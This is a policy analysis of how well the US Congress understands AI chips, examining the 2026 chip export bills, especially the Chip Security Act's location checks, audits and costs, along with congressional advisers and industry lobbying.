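Members of Congress need to know a technical fact if a mistake about it would make a law fail however well the agency carried it out. Nobody expects them to calculate a chip's total processing performance, but at least four facts about AI chips meet that test.

| Fact | What goes wrong if a bill ignores it |
|---|---|
| People can use a chip from another country | A ban on exports leaves renting untouched |
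| Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but running one takes only a few | Officials spend their time on small shipments that matter little |
| Anyone can copy an open-weight model | Members expect chip controls to take away abilities that China already has |
| Chips improve every year or two | A limit fixed in law is soon out of date |

The Bureau of Industry and Security had long treated rented computing power as a service outside its rules, and Congress missed this gap when it rewrote the export law in 2018. The omission was understandable at the time, but the gap stayed open for eight more years.

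Members of Congress can leave thresholds and formulas to an agency, mainly because an agency can correct its mistakes faster. BIS misjudged the condition that let Nvidia sell the H800, but it changed the rule about a year later, whereas Congress would have had to pass another law.

### Evidence about members and their staff

No published study appears to have tested members of Congress on how AI works. People who doubt that members understand technology usually cite hearings, such as the one in 2018 where Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money if its users paid nothing. Hatch may have known the answer and wanted it on the record, and one exchange is weak evidence about all 535 members.

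An experiment by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff is more systematic, though it involved state legislators. They emailed more than 7,000 legislators about AI policy, offering some expert information and others a story. The legislators responded to the stories about as much as to the expert information. This suggests that expertise is no better than a story at getting their attention, though the experiment didn't measure what they knew.

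The evidence about the help available to members of Congress is firmer than the evidence about their own understanding of technology. From 1974 to 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, overseen by a board split equally between the parties. The office published about 750 studies, including one in 1979 on technology and trade with the Soviet bloc. A new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995, when it had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. House committees lost about a third of their staff at the same time.

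A study by the Office of Technology Assessment could take two years, by which time Congress had often voted, and some Republicans thought the office's criticism of missile defence was partisan. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against doing so. House appropriators proposed $6 million the following year, but Congress dropped the money from the final spending law. A review that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing agencies instead.

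Few congressional staff have technical training. In the mid-2010s Travis Moore, who founded the TechCongress fellowship to place technologists in congressional offices, counted seven with such training among about 3,500 legislative staff. The count was informal, and Moore had a reason to want a low number, but even if he missed nine out of ten, the true share was only 2 per cent. A few members of Congress have technical backgrounds. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois described himself as "Congress' chip designer, AI programmer, and PhD physicist" in a statement published by the Democrats on the Select Committee on the CCP, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has a master's degree in AI.

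### Where Congress gets advice now

Congress is better advised than it appears from these numbers. GAO, its auditing agency, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that soon had more than a hundred staff, nearly as many as the old office had. The House Select Committee on China has investigated chip smuggling and Chinese AI companies since 2023, although it cannot send bills to the House floor. Fellowships such as Moore's add engineers to members' offices, but a fellow usually stays about a year, and the Chip Security Act has been in Congress longer than that.

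The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, may have been the most useful of these advisers. In March 2021 it recommended that the United States stay two generations ahead of China in chips and work with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment. Congress therefore had a good account of the chokepoints nineteen months before the executive branch imposed the first general chip controls.

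Advice to Congress does not always inform its hearings. When Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that the race with China was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems", according to the transcript published by Hendrix. The difference between open and closed systems is important for chip policy because China's armed forces can download an open-weight model without buying a chip.

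Other senators did better. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Andy Kim of New Jersey pressed Huang on how Nvidia oversees companies that rent out its chips, possibly to customers linked to China's military. Kim had identified the main weakness of any control based on a chip's location. Katie Britt of Alabama called Huang's wish to sell older chips to China "totally unacceptable". Whether she is right depends largely on how many are sold, since a few hundred H200s would change little, but tens of thousands could train a strong model. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska focused on Huang's credibility and private life. Mollman and Feldman picked dramatic moments, so these exchanges are not a fair sample of the hearing.

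### The main bills in December 2026

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so members like to attach other measures to it. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) names the three chip bills in this year's text. The House could vote on the defence bill within days.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on 8 December 2026 |
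|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require a way of detecting whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country | In the defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China | In the defence bill, in a softened form |
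| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export control law to chips that people use over a network | Passed the House in January 2026; not one of the three attached bills |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China | Dropped from the defence bill in December 2025; not one of the three attached bills |

Parts of the two bills outside the package have survived in other forms. The January 2026 rule on the H200 requires exporters to certify that Chinese sales will not delay American orders. Protecting those orders was the main purpose of the GAIN AI Act. BIS's November rule covers much of the rented computing power that the Remote Access Security Act was meant to reach. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also require Commerce to license remote access. If enacted,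 that requirement would still bind a future administration that withdrew BIS's rule.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict the president more than it would restrict China. BIS normally refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, so a ban would mainly stop Trump from trading them for concessions.

Little about the chips had changed since the spring, so engineering explains little of the package's timing. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, as Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) dates his first sign of support to 3 December, the day of the hearing. Shepardson and Freifeld connect the bills' momentum to the revelations about Huang's affair.

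Senators can also be careless with non-technical figures, such as poll results. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Jim Banks, the Senate champion of the AI OVERWATCH Act, saying that over 60 per cent of Americans opposed sending China the highest-end chips. In the survey he cited, 57 per cent supported strict limits on those sales. The higher figure, 64 per cent, came from a broader question about whether policy should prioritize denying China a military advantage in AI.

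### Testing the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act depends more directly on engineering than the other bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Its House sponsor offered a revised text in June, and the version in the defence bill may differ in detail. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give Commerce 210 days to report on possible "chip security mechanisms" and a year to require one for AI chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose on-site audits, written assurances from an American company that controls the chips, or location checks that time a chip's replies to a trusted server.

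The assumption that a year is long enough to introduce location checks for AI chips is reasonable. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think companies could do it in about a year, and engineers have already built a rough prototype for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2024 study that puts costs at less than $1 million for the chips' firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on the same study but gives a cost of less than $1 million over several years. Even the highest figure is less than Nvidia's recent operating profit for half an hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years, but Nvidia has since developed its own location software.

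Location checks will reveal only some diversion. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip can respond to a server only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network. The servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China before their supposed owner ever used them. A location check would have received no response from them, but it would also receive none from chips waiting in a warehouse. To tell them apart, Commerce would need a register of every chip and a deadline for switching it on. The June text allows Commerce to keep such a record but does not require it. Location checks would also miss rented chips.

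Software-based location checks are probably enough against ordinary resellers but not against a government. The June text does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to chips for these checks, so they would probably rely on the secret keys that Nvidia's chips already contain. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) explains that Nvidia did not design this system to withstand advanced physical attacks. An attacker with an ion beam or a laser microscope might extract a key and use it to have a decoy answer in the chip's place.

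Tee and Happel suggest identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of a chip race one another to update a counter, and the order in which they finish forms a fingerprint. In tests on 24 H200s, it identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from one run, and every time when it used the better of two runs. But a run takes about 2.9 seconds. If a smuggler could make the program 1 per cent faster, the chip would answer 29 milliseconds early. A signal in optical fibre covers about 5,800 kilometres in that time, or 2,900 kilometres each way on a round trip, so the chip could be that much farther away without seeming late. That is more than the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres. The method needs much more work before anyone could use it to enforce a law.

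Chips near China's border are another difficulty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls network checks insufficient on their own and suggests authenticated satellite signals where accuracy matters most. These signals would require a receiver, and the June text lets Commerce decide whether to ask for such hardware.

Audits can replace location checks if they are unpredictable. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. The Super Micro defendants allegedly used their dummy servers to prepare in this way. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines work. They also describe a cheaper alternative, in which officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two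 to deliver those chips to a nearby American embassy.

Random requests are effective even with a small sample. If an owner has secretly sold a tenth of its chips, 30 random requests have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one chip it cannot produce. The June text does not mention this method, but its definition of a security mechanism is broad enough to include it.

**BIS can handle the results.** The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million between 2026 and 2031. Chips also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as replacement. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators physically replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, about 9,000 of two million chips abroad would stop responding each year,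 or 900 for each new employee. Ten people could handle that number if chip owners reported replacements and software sorted the reports, but they could not investigate every missed check.

The bill would work best against careless or small-scale smugglers and worst against well-funded groups that divert chips before installing them. Senator Cotton, its Senate sponsor, seems to understand this, since his office conceded in a letter that "no tool is foolproof". Members have also listened to criticism of the more drastic proposals. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster's original plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy had warned that the bill could create new vulnerabilities. The June text does not direct Commerce to require a "kill switch" or any feature that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity.

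### What companies tell Congress

Congress can't judge these bills without help from chip makers, who know the most about how their products work but also have a great deal to lose from a strict law. In March 2026 the industry's main trade group, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill's tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Semiconductor Industry Association, *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act*, 2026). But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said that of course they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026), adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Foster was one of the few members who could ask the question in enough detail to get a useful answer.

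A technical fact can also be accurate but misleading. In May 2025 Huang dismissed reports of diversion partly on the ground that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). But smugglers can use a freight company, and each milling machine that Toshiba Machine shipped to Leningrad weighed more than a hundred times as much. A member of Congress would not have needed an engineering degree to see the flaw in Huang's argument.

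The industry's lobbying has had some success. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders against the GAIN AI Act three months before those leaders dropped it. The original Chip Security Act gave Commerce 180 days to require tracking, and the current text gives it a year. Rehman assumes that lobbying caused the change. This is plausible but unproven, because a longer deadline also gives engineers time to test a system. Companies also want different things. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies backed the bill in a letter to congressional leaders, arguing that verified chips would lead to faster export approvals and larger sales.

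Supporters of the controls also have interests at stake. Grunewald works for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which calls for stronger enforcement and published the low estimates of what location checks would cost. Happel works for TamperSec, a hardware security company that could benefit if customers worry about stolen keys. Executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sat on the National Security Commission on AI, and Politico reported in 2023 that a foundation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic was funding AI fellows in congressional offices. Anthropic wants tighter controls on its Chinese competitors. Congress is unlikely to find well-informed advisers with no stake in the result, so it needs staff who can check the advice it gets.

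### Would an expert agency do better?

BIS often makes better technical decisions than Congress because it has engineers, licence records and confidential information from companies. Its total processing performance formula, which members of Congress would have struggled to write, is harder to evade than the two-part test it replaced. But the agency is short of resources. Avellar and Grunewald describe its technology as outdated, and S&P Global (2026) reported concerns in April about staff shortages in export control. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still not be enough.

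Expertise helps only if officials use it. Commerce delayed listing Megaspeed largely because its leaders disagreed with other officials about how China would react and how much to risk, and technical knowledge had little to do with the delay.

The Chip Security Act would nevertheless leave its most important choices to Commerce. The committee's March text, which Rehman quotes, required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that failed their checks. Under the June text, the rule only "may include" one. The June text also limits the tracking requirement to whatever is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, so a reluctant secretary could keep the requirement weak by recommending little. Courts could do little about it, because the text extends the 2018 Act's exemption from most ordinary judicial review to these rules. Members would not need technical knowledge of chips to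 make the reporting duty compulsory again, since that would take changing only one word.
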